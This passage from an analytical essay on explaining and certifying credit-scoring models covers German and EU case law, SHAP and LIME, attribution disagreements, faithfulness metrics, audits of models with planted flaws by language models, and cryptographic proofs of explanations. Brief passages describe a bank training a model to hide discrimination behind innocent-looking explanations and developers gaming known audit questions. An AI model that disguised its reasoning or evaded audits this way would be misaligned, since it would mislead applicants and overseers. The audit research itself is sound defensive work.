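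But the BGH made it much easier to prove that a score was decisive. The claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that an adverse decision followed at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Rijo (2026) points out in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that six higher regional courts had demanded more from claimants. A lower court, LG Bayreuth, had already taken a similar approach in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), presuming that a business that pays for scores relies on them.

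If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data, such as past defaults or credit use, and how it weighted the types against each other. A table of ratings from "++" to "--" is not enough. SCHUFA must also address obvious discrepancies, such as widely differing scores, and cannot refuse to explain simply by calling its method a trade secret. Under this standard, the invented lender above could not send a letter that mentioned only the missing €500, because it would have to explain how it weighs income, debt and time at the address.

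According to Pfitzer, the BGH also held that the GDPR gives no right to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. The claimant can find out how SCHUFA weighed his data but has no right under the GDPR to learn how reliable the resulting score is. The expert group counts error rates and limitations as part of communication, so a company could meet the BGH's requirements and still fail the communication criterion.

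### Whether the Court asks for too much

The CJEU requires an explanation that is concise and describes what the company actually did. This is easy for a scorecard. It is harder for a neural network with millions of weights, because a complete account would be too long and the post-hoc methods that produce shorter ones may be wrong. Górski, writing about credit scoring in general, argues that some of the information may be infeasible to produce and that lay people can make little use of the output of tools built for engineers. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply on paper without telling applicants anything useful.

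One reply is that the company chose the network, and can switch to a model it can explain if it cannot explain its refusals. The Court's refusal to accept complexity as an excuse lends this some support. The reply seems reasonable for credit, where Górski reports that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough. It is also more plausible because the Court requires a company to convey the procedure and principles, but lets it leave out most of the arithmetic.

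Górski proposes asking for justification instead of technical explanation. A judge has to give reasons based on the facts and the law, but doesn't have to describe her brain activity. A bank should likewise set out the facts, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them to the refusal. An applicant could contest this justification much more easily than a list of weights, for instance by arguing that a missed payment was the bank's mistake.

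But a good justification can misstate why a decision was made. A bank whose network relied on her postcode could still write a convincing letter about her missed payments, and she would never learn that she had grounds to complain of discrimination. Górski's proposal would make explanations more useful, but the Court's test also requires the letter to give the reasons the company actually applied. A bank that keeps its neural network has to find those reasons with post-hoc methods, and two common methods can produce different main reasons for the same refusal.

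## Feature attribution methods: why explanations of the same decision disagree

LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods for explaining a complex model's output. Both give each input a number, called its attribution, but they calculate it differently. Even SHAP by itself can give two different numbers for the same input and the same model without any error in the arithmetic. To check an attribution, an assessor therefore has to know what it is supposed to measure.

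### How LIME and SHAP calculate an explanation

LIME, introduced in 2016, approximates the model near one case with a linear formula. To explain why a loan applicant was refused, the software makes perhaps 3,000 altered copies of her data, such as one with slightly more income and another with one fewer missed payment. It runs the model on every copy and fits the formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most similar to her original data. If the formula adds seven percentage points of risk for each missed payment, LIME reports that figure as the explanation.

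LIME's result depends on which copies count as near. Suppose the model's risk estimate jumps from 10 to 30 per cent between one and two missed payments and then stays flat. For an applicant with three missed payments, LIME would give them almost no weight if it used only copies with two to four, but a lot of weight if it used a wider range.

SHAP, from 2017, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. Imagine revealing her data to the model one item at a time and noting how far the output moves at each step. The movement depends on the order, so the Shapley value of an input is its average over all possible orders. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification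 in explainable AI*, give a formula that, for a model with $n$ inputs, is equivalent to

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T:\, i \notin T} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[g(T \cup \{i\}) - g(T)\bigr]$$

where $T$ runs over the sets of inputs that could come before input $i$, and $g(T)$ is the model's output when it has only those, measured from the average. The fraction gives every order equal weight. An exact calculation needs $g$ for every possible set of inputs. That means 128 sets for seven inputs and more than a million for twenty, so the common version called KernelSHAP usually works from a sample.

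The formula does not specify what values to use for the inputs the software has not yet revealed. A model needs a value for every input before it can run, so the software has to fill in the missing ones.

### Two correct answers for one prediction

For example, suppose a model with two inputs returns the first one, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, the two inputs are always equal. Both are 1 in half of the cases and −1 in the other half, so the average output is 0. The case to explain is $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, where the output is 1.

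Attribution methods fill in a missing input by drawing its value either independently, from everyone in the data, or conditionally, only from people who match on the inputs already revealed.

| Inputs revealed | Average output, independent draws | Average output, conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when $x_2$ comes first. With independent draws, knowing $x_2$ changes nothing, because the model never uses it. With conditional draws, knowing that $x_2$ is 1 means that $x_1$ must be 1 as well, so the expected output rises to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

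$$\text{independent: } \phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \quad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0$$

$$\text{conditional: } \phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12$$

Independent draws show which inputs the model uses. Conditional draws show which inputs carry information about its output. Both calculations are right.

Janzing and colleagues work through a similar example and accept only independent draws, because an explanation should not credit an input that the model does not use. They point out that SHAP's inventors defined the method with conditional draws but calculated it with independent ones as an approximation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither kind of draw is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application.

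That seems the better position. The European Court of Justice wants a refused applicant to understand which of her data the lender used, and independent draws fit that purpose. But a regulator might want to know whether refusals are linked to nationality, and conditional draws would show that link even if the model uses the applicant's postcode and ignores the nationality field.

Both kinds of draw also have practical problems. Independent draws can create people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and nobody knows whether the model's output for such a person means anything. Conditional draws avoid this, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) explains that an exact calculation needs a separate probability distribution for every set of inputs. In practice someone has to estimate these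 distributions, and the estimates can be wrong.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that anyone who reports "the Shapley value" of an input without specifying how they treated missing inputs has not reported a definite quantity. The same applies to a certificate that states only "Explanations use SHAP", because the second input above could then receive either no credit or half of it.

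### How often methods disagree, and how people choose

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanations of the same decision disagree. They asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement and turned the answers into six measures, such as the share of top-ranked inputs that two explanations have in common. They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to tiny changes in each input. The data covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

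A neural network rated 4,937 defendants on seven inputs. Ten of the 15 pairs of attribution methods used to explain its ratings ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which has twenty inputs. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they rated whole regions of an image, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods, which rated single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

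The explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and a Shapley value describes the distance from an average. But these figures show that the choice of method matters a great deal, so the way people choose is worrying.

In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies each looked at five pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. Participants who saw a disagreement chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the pairs that included it, but chose one of the gradient methods in only 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared. Another third were that the explanation matched the participant's intuition, which tests whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the model.

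Krishna and colleagues also report that 86 per cent of responses, from only 14 people, described either a personal rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements between explanations in their work. The 2024 journal version still reports that practitioners often rely on ad hoc rules. An assessor who receives a single explanation in a provider's file may not know that there was a disagreement to resolve.

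### Explanations that survive the destruction of the model

One way to eliminate bad methods is to break the model on purpose. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that do this. One is the test with shuffled labels in the Fraunhofer catalogue. The other replaces a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the heat maps before and after. In both tests, the maps should change.

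Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed the test because their maps changed when the researchers destroyed parts of the network. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced practically the same maps however much of the network the researchers destroyed. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

The result for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, poses the biggest problem for visual inspection of heat maps. After randomisation, the bird in one test photograph was still recognisable in the map, so a person judging by eye would probably have accepted it. But the map now described a different network. Its pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely, and its correlation with the original fell to about zero.

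*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test's results depend on the images used, which makes the test look less decisive. When each image contained two objects and the network had to learn about only one of them, Guided Backpropagation also passed, because its maps highlighted the right object. A method may therefore fail partly because the test image contains a single object and nothing else worth highlighting.

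Sarpong and Commey's table of published results also has no entry for LIME, KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees). So the best-known check for heat maps provides little evidence about the methods a bank would probably use.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Even if a method passes every such check, its attributions may not tell a refused applicant whether earning €100 more would help.

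Two networks can give a loan applicant the same Shapley values even when they would require opposite advice. Suppose both use only income, and both put her risk of default at 31 per cent, compared with an average of 12 per cent. Shapley values have to add up to the difference between her risk and the average, so her income gets +19 percentage points in both cases. Yet if she earned more, her risk would fall in the first network and rise slightly in the second.

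*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the credit it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

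Now let someone use only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model shows near a given case, for example whether risk rises or falls with income. Call the worst-case probability of recognising one behaviour the sensitivity, and of recognising the other the specificity. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gets one half for each, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

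The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the input can vary around the case in question, and some of the data that define the average lie outside that neighbourhood. Second, the model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a different one further away. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption, but linear scorecards do not, and for them these methods recover the effect of each input exactly.

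The proof concerns worst-case networks, and attributions might work better on real ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably, and on images every method was near chance.

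Their remedy is to define the question and answer it by testing the model directly, by changing the applicant's income and running the model again. They calculate that, for a group of ten inputs and a model whose output changes smoothly, about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant effect more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms. A credit model could probably complete that many runs in seconds.

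*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for every number of inputs from four up, there are yes-or-no models in which an irrelevant input gets the largest Shapley value in at least one case. An input is irrelevant here if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that settles the outcome. The proof does not show how common such cases are in practice.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examined what happens when a provider retrains its model. If two inputs are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, equally good training runs can lean on either of them. Caraker and colleagues proved, with a computer-checked proof, that a ranking of inputs then cannot reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order, all at once. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of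 77 public datasets. (They also summarise the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. They can, since SHAP has both.)

Averaging the attributions of 25 or more trained models makes the ranking of inputs stable but produces ties between correlated inputs. The average is useful for describing what a bank's data and training method tend to produce. It is less useful to an applicant refused on the basis of one model, because it also describes at least 24 models that were not used to assess her application. Even when the ranking differs between models, each version can be accurate for its own model, so a provider that retrains every quarter should expect its stated reasons to change even if nothing else does.

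### Tests of faithfulness that contradict each other

It would help if an assessor could measure how faithful each explanation is and choose the one that scores best. Researchers have proposed many measures of faithfulness. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compared several on tabular data, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) showed that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

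Two of these criteria, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are easy to confuse. Sufficiency measures whether the stated reason alone is enough to keep the output high. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the stated reason is removed. Suppose a model starts from a default risk of 5 per cent. It adds 20 percentage points if the applicant has missed payments, high debts or both, and 10 points if she is new in her job. An applicant with all three problems has a risk of 35 per cent. One explanation of this result names her missed payments, and another names her new job.

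| Stated reason | Risk with only this problem | Risk with this problem removed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 25 per cent | 35 per cent |
| New job | 15 per cent | 25 per cent |

The two tests give different results, and neither is wrong. The missed payments score higher on sufficiency because they keep the risk at 25 per cent on their own, but the new job scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing the missed payments changes nothing while her debts remain.

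A third criterion, infidelity, tests whether the attributions predict how much the model's output changes when the inputs are altered. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three criteria can conflict. They also rewrite eight criteria in a common form and find that the criteria differ in which altered cases they compare, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results.

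Like SHAP, most of these tests can create unrealistic cases when they remove inputs. ROAR avoids this by removing the supposedly important inputs from all the data and training a new model. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random inputs, the attributions were informative. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but it takes a lot of computation and measures the new model rather than the one that made the decision.

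Shanklin and colleagues argue that the explanations themselves cause the conflict. "Missed payments: +14" could mean that the missed payments were enough for a refusal, that the refusal depended on them, or that they account for a certain share of the risk. The explanation cannot be tested until someone decides which of these it means.

American lenders must send applicants a notice giving the reasons when they refuse credit. Wells Fargo researchers proposed choosing these reasons with a form of Shapley value that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A late payment adds 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice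 with two reasons lists the late payment and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

### A single score for certification

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing such results to one "Trust Score" so that they can be used for certification. The score gives equal weight to robustness and fidelity. Robustness is how little an explanation changes when slight noise is added to the input. Fidelity is measured by replacing the top-ranked inputs with average values and running the model again.

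One study tested LIME and SHAP on models that predict malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar, from 253 records with 83 inputs each. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each method did better on one half of the score. SHAP was more robust (0.902 against 0.700), while LIME had slightly higher fidelity (0.875 against 0.858 with the top three inputs removed). SHAP scored higher overall (0.850 against 0.756), but the overall scores don't show that LIME did better on fidelity.

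A more serious problem is that the published formula for fidelity gives high values to explanations that name unimportant inputs. Fidelity is 1 minus the relative change in the prediction when the top inputs are removed. If removing them cuts a prediction from 0.8 to 0.2, fidelity is 0.25, and if removing them changes nothing, it is 1. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret high values the other way round. They take LIME's fidelity of 0.984 for their neural network as proof that the three inputs LIME ranked highest were important, although removing those inputs had changed the prediction by an average of 1.6 per cent.

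Correcting the inverted measure puts SHAP ahead of LIME for that network. The published scores are 0.812 for LIME and 0.729 for SHAP, but recalculating them from the published figures gives about 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP. After the correction, the two halves of the score conflict for this network as well, because LIME is more robust and SHAP is more faithful. An assessor who gave robustness three quarters of the weight would put LIME ahead again.

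Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge that the weights require judgement and that fidelity loses its meaning for overconfident models. One of their overconfident models had a fidelity score of about 0.62 whether they removed 3 inputs or 82. In their audit, they also usefully found that a model with almost perfect predictions can produce explanations in which every input scores zero, but they found this by looking at the separate results.

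A combined score can be valid for a narrow purpose, such as comparing two versions of the same system, if that purpose justifies the weights. It is a poor basis for a certificate when its parts conflict, because a high score on one property can offset a failure on another. For example, an explanation that never changes scores perfectly on robustness even if it is false, but a false reason is unacceptable in a refusal letter however stable it is. An assessor would do better to set a minimum for each property and report the results separately, as a vehicle inspector does with brakes and headlights.

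### The case for fixing the method in advance

Defenders of attributions can accept nearly all of this. Measurements often depend on a convention, and people use them once they have agreed on one. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is acceptable for attributions to change with the baseline (the reference case or population from which the method measures), because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. They consider it a failure when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. Shanklin and colleagues likewise hold that faithfulness can be judged once someone has specified the claim and justified it for the use in question.

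For the bank's credit model, a specification might contain:

- the question, which is what raised this applicant's risk compared with people just above the bar for approval;
- the method and its version, with missing inputs drawn independently from those people;
- a test in which the assessor resets each stated reason to its reference value, runs the same version of the model again and requires the risk to fall by at least three points;
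- a further test that resets pairs of inputs together, to catch combinations like the one in the American example.

Shanklin and colleagues support this kind of reference group because a refusal notice should show where the application fell short. In their own example, the Wells Fargo researchers used a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile for every input. An applicant compared with that profile might learn that her income was far below that of the bank's best customers, even though it was enough for the loan.

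The defenders' reply is convincing for purposes this narrow. It also partly answers the certification experts who thought nobody could measure explainability, since "the risk falls by three points" is easy to measure. But the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies. A fixed method will give the same attribution every time, but the bank could not use that attribution to promise that a higher income would help. To promise that, it would have to run the model with the higher income.

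The method should also be settled before the assessment, preferably by someone other than the provider, because a provider with an interest in the result can influence post-hoc explanations. Even then, a sensible specification might miss a model that relies on a forbidden input. The most direct way to find out is to test the specification on a model with a known flaw.

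## Audits of models with planted flaws: how an explanation can be tested

Nobody knows the true reasons for a neural network's refusals, so an assessor has nothing to check an explanation of a real credit model against. The assessor can partly solve this problem by planting a flaw in a copy of the model. If they make the copy raise the estimated risk of everyone in three postcodes, they know that a correct explanation of those applicants' scores has to include the postcode.

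In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used planted flaws to test GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, as an auditor. Its task was to describe other models rather than its own reasoning.

### Thirty-two models and 24 flaws

Liu and Yang trained their models on the earlier patients in a public database of 19,435 people from a 1990s stroke trial. Each model uses 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and symptoms, to predict either death within six months or a wider outcome, death or dependency. For each outcome, they trained four kinds of model: a logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum; an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one curve per input and terms for a few pairs of inputs; gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees; and a neural network. They then made three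 flawed copies of each of these eight clean models.

| Flaw | What Liu and Yang changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | Lowered the log-odds by 1 for 6 to 13 per cent of patients | Women who have lost half their field of vision |
| Reversed risk factor | Turned a known effect into its opposite | An irregular heartbeat lowers the risk of death |
| Implausible step | Raised or lowered the log-odds by 1 above a cut-off | Risk jumps at the age of 69 |

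The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Lowering the log-odds by 1 cuts a 50 per cent risk of death to 27 per cent, so these were large flaws.

GPT-6 Astra could write code that ran a model on invented patients, but it saw only the predictions. It was told to give a surrogate formula and a list of problems of these three kinds, but not that any problems had been planted. It audited each model three times, for a total of 96 runs. In six more runs it also had the weights of the two clean neural networks. Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules before the first run and had a program apply them. They also screened the auditor's code for attempts to look inside the tool and found none in the 96 runs.

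### What the auditor found, and what it reported wrongly

The surrogates reproduced 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' log-odds on later patients, compared with 95.9 per cent for a simpler surrogate that the researchers fitted themselves. But the surrogates were very long, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the simpler one. A doctor could hardly use a formula of that length as an explanation, although a program can test it.

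The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, usually listing it first. Its three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is best counted as 23 of 24 flaws found (95 per cent confidence interval 80 to 99 per cent). It missed the smallest reversal, in a logistic regression in which a disorder of spatial perception now lowered the predicted risk of death. Even this flaw mattered, because for a patient with a 20 per cent risk without the disorder, the altered model would estimate a risk of about 16 per cent with it, while the clean model would estimate 25.

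False alarms were the bigger problem. The auditor reported 1,132 problems, of which a program could check 1,089, and 60 per cent of those failed the check. To pass, a reported problem mostly needed an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Liu and Yang examined the 655 failures. In 412 cases the reported feature existed but was too small, and in 79 the model behaved as described for at least one patient in twenty. They could not find the other 164 in the model. Runs on clean models produced an average of 17 reports, compared with 10 for runs on flawed ones, so an assessor could not conclude from the existence of a list that something was wrong.

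Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. They admit the comparison is uneven, because they wrote the script knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. The script also measured problems the same way the check did.

Even a faithful description of a model can be wrong about patients. The auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and only 11 per cent of them held in patients who joined the trial later. For random pairs of inputs, the figure was 6 per cent.

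### Using planted flaws in a certification

A bank's assessor could plant a flaw in a copy of the credit model and run the provider's explanation software on it. If the software uses Shapley values, explains log-odds and draws missing inputs independently, the assessor can calculate how the explanation should change. Suppose the assessor adds 1 to the log-odds of default in three postcodes where 5 per cent of applicants live. Because Shapley values are linear, the new explanation should equal the old one plus an explanation of the added rule. For an applicant from one of those postcodes, the Shapley value of her postcode should therefore rise by 0.95 (1 minus the average of 0.05), and the values of her other inputs should stay the same. If the software attributes some of the increase to her income, it is not calculating what the provider says it does.

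The assessor would have to keep secret which flaws were planted and use flaws of different sizes, including some that depend on a combination of inputs, such as postcode and age. Unaltered copies of the model would also help, because they would show how often the method raises a false alarm.

The 96 per cent detection rate, however, does not apply to real flaws. Liu and Yang used one language model and one much-studied dataset with 25 well-defined inputs, and their instructions named the kinds of problem to look for. A real flaw may be of a kind nobody thought to name. Real flaws also come from training, whereas Liu and Yang added theirs to the finished model. Their earlier paper, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), covered flaws from training, using simulated patients. One network learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took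 dying patients home. With a tool for calculations, GPT-6 Astra identified this group in all six runs.

A certificate also depends on recognising a model without flaws, which seems to be harder than finding a flaw. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) describes a test of this on small networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received the weights and the written rules but could not run code. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks but cleared only two of five healthy ones when it was not forced to answer. Nusrat and Nusrat consider the result for healthy networks more important for clinical approval. Running the networks on about 400,000 requests and comparing their decisions with the rules separated every flawed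 network from every healthy one in less than a second. This works only where someone can write down the correct decision for every case, which a bank cannot do for credit risk.

### Why random checks rarely test a local explanation

Without an answer key, an assessor can still test whether an explanation predicts the model's decisions. Suppose the explanation implies a simple rule, and the assessor compares the rule with the model on $n$ random cases. If the true mismatch rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no mismatch is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

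$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred checks without a mismatch show that the mismatch rate is below about 1 per cent. This is good evidence about average behaviour but weak evidence about rare cases. For example, Nusrat and Nusrat planted a flaw that appeared only when a request named a missing structure and the treated volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. About one in 400 of their random requests met both conditions, so a set of 300 would include no such request almost half the time.

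Local explanations are much worse in this respect. Suppose an explanation holds only for people close to the applicant, within a tenth of the range of each of ten inputs. If the inputs are independent and evenly spread, the share of cases in this region is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

An assessor who ran a billion random cases would probably never hit the region. Real applicants cluster, so the share of them in the region may be much larger, but it still tends to shrink quickly as the number of inputs grows.

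*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves a theorem about this difficulty. It defines an explanation as a region around a person and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions in that region. The auditor has to estimate how many explanations have a rule that is wrong too often inside its region. If the smallest region contains a share $\lambda$ of the population, the auditor needs roughly $1/\lambda$ cases. With many fewer, for any auditor there is some model and some set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time.

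The theorem is a worst-case result. It assumes that at least one input varies continuously, as income does, and that $\lambda$ is small compared with the error the auditor will tolerate. It does not cover SHAP, because a Shapley value comes with no region. For certification, the most important condition is that the auditor sees only randomly drawn people, with their decisions and explanations, and cannot choose whom to look at. A consumer group that collects refusal letters is in this position.

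Some explanations, such as anchors, are less local. An anchor is a rule, such as "at least two missed payments and an income below €2,000", that almost always leads to the same decision. If 4 per cent of applicants meet this rule, about 400 of 10,000 past decisions can test it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that outsiders can audit anchors when there are few inputs. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) confirmed from a more general theory that such an audit needs a lot of data when there are many small, separate regions.

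An assessor who can query the model avoids the problem by testing each explanation inside the region it covers. They could pick 300 refused applicants at random, create 300 altered copies of each within the region of that applicant's explanation, and run the model on all 90,000 copies. An explanation that was wrong for more than 2 per cent of its region would pass all 300 of its checks less than once in 400 times. If all 300 explanations passed, at most about 1 per cent of refused applicants would have an explanation that bad.

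For this test, the provider has to state the region and what the explanation predicts inside it. The result also depends on how the assessor chooses the copies. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which most test cases lay some distance from the person concerned, where the surrogate happened to match the model better. The average score was correct, but it overstated the explanation's accuracy near that person. An assessor should therefore report the mismatch rate near the applicant separately.

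### What queries, weights and training records can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes access to a system's answers (black-box), to its inner workings (white-box), and to information about how the developer built and uses it (outside-the-box).

| Access | What an assessor can verify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions and explanations | Contradictions between similar cases | Most explanations with small regions |
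| Queries | Whether an explanation holds in its stated region; whether a planted flaw shows up | Rare flaws that no query hits; whether the bank uses the same model |
| Weights | Recalculated gradients; inputs chosen to make the model fail; for small networks, a proof that a stated rule always holds | Where a flaw came from |
| Training records | Errors in the data; choices the developer made; attempts to fix known problems | How the finished model behaves |

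Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough because they show only the failures that someone happens to trigger, whereas an assessor with the weights can use gradients to search for the worst cases. They also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers without fixing the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit and says their main strength is that the answers show how the system really behaves.

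Liu and Yang's experiments suggest that access to the weights adds little for small models with a few dozen inputs. In the stroke study, the surrogates for the two clean neural networks were almost equally accurate with weights (95.1 per cent) and without (94.7 per cent). That comparison included no flawed models, but in their earlier simulations Liu and Yang found the under-recorded group in all three runs with the weights and all three without. These results support using queries as the normal test for a credit model, and the AI Act already makes it difficult for an outside assessor to get more than query access. The results don't refute Casper and colleagues, who were mostly concerned with much larger systems that accept any text or image.

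Querying a network can show that it gives women farmers over 65 a suspiciously low risk of death, but only the training records can show that deaths in this group are missing from the data. A provider that corrected the network's output without learning this might train the next version on the same records.

Providers often object that such access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting assessors run their own analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or inviting them to work on the company's premises under confidentiality rules, as financial auditors do.

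### Proving that an explanation came from the right model

A bank could show the assessor one model and use another, or decide with one model and explain with a more harmless one. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, developed a cryptographic defence that keeps the model secret. It works in three steps:

1. The bank publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. The string does not reveal the weights, and the bank cannot later produce different weights that fit it.
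2. For each applicant, the bank calculates the decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which is a file that lets others confirm a calculation without seeing the secret data in it.
3. The applicant's software checks the proof against the commitment.

LIME works with randomly altered copies of the applicant's data, so a bank could repeat the draw until it got an explanation it liked. To prevent this, Yadav and colleagues generate the copies from two random numbers, one that the bank fixes in advance and one that the applicant sends. To save time, they prove that the fitted formula's error is within a small margin of the lowest possible, instead of repeating LIME's fitting procedure inside the proof.

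For neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors. Checking it took 0.12 seconds, and the file was about 13 kilobytes. A version that first looks for the nearest case with the opposite decision took almost five minutes. These networks had only two layers of 16 units. Even so, a bank with 10,000 applications a day would need about 250 hours of server time for each day's proofs, which means running eleven such servers, though it could reduce this by producing proofs only for refusals. For the largest AI models, *Beyond Training* (2026) puts the cost of proving even an ordinary output orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable.

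For small models, the method could show whether a certificate still covers the model in use. If the assessor printed the commitment on the certificate, any applicant could check that her explanation came from the certified version. A bank that retrained its model would need a new commitment, and anyone could see that it didn't match the one on the certificate.

But the proof covers only the calculation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank can train a model to discriminate while producing innocent-looking explanations, by penalizing explanations that reveal the discrimination during training. The explanation would then be correctly calculated, come from the committed model and still mislead the applicant. *ZKBoost* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a proof of training for a common kind of gradient-boosted trees. The proof shows that the model results from a committed set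 of data and a stated training procedure. It would fail if the bank had added a secret penalty, but it would not detect that deaths were missing from the data.

An honest, correctly calculated explanation can also reveal almost nothing about a model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask which models a person can rule out after receiving an explanation. Suppose a refused applicant learns that, at her present income, her estimated risk falls by two percentage points per €100. If the model could be any smooth function, the risk might start rising again one euro above that income, so she can't conclude anything about earning €100 more. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative in this sense for smooth functions in general, as are Shapley values for decision trees of unlimited depth. A limited number of further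 explanations does not help.

The explanation becomes informative if the bank can also guarantee that the rate changes by at most one point for every €100 of income. Earning €100 more will then lower her risk by between 1.5 and 2.5 points. The bank may find it difficult to establish this guarantee for its neural network. For decision trees, Günther and colleagues show that limiting the depth is enough to make Shapley values informative, and an assessor can confirm a tree's depth by looking at it.

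## Pneumonia and credit risk: certifying a model that can be read directly

Assessors need planted flaws and thousands of queries to test a neural network because they cannot read it directly. A provider can avoid much of this work by building an interpretable model, whose calculation is itself the explanation. The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from a hospital project where researchers found a dangerous pattern only because one of their models was readable.

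### The asthma rule

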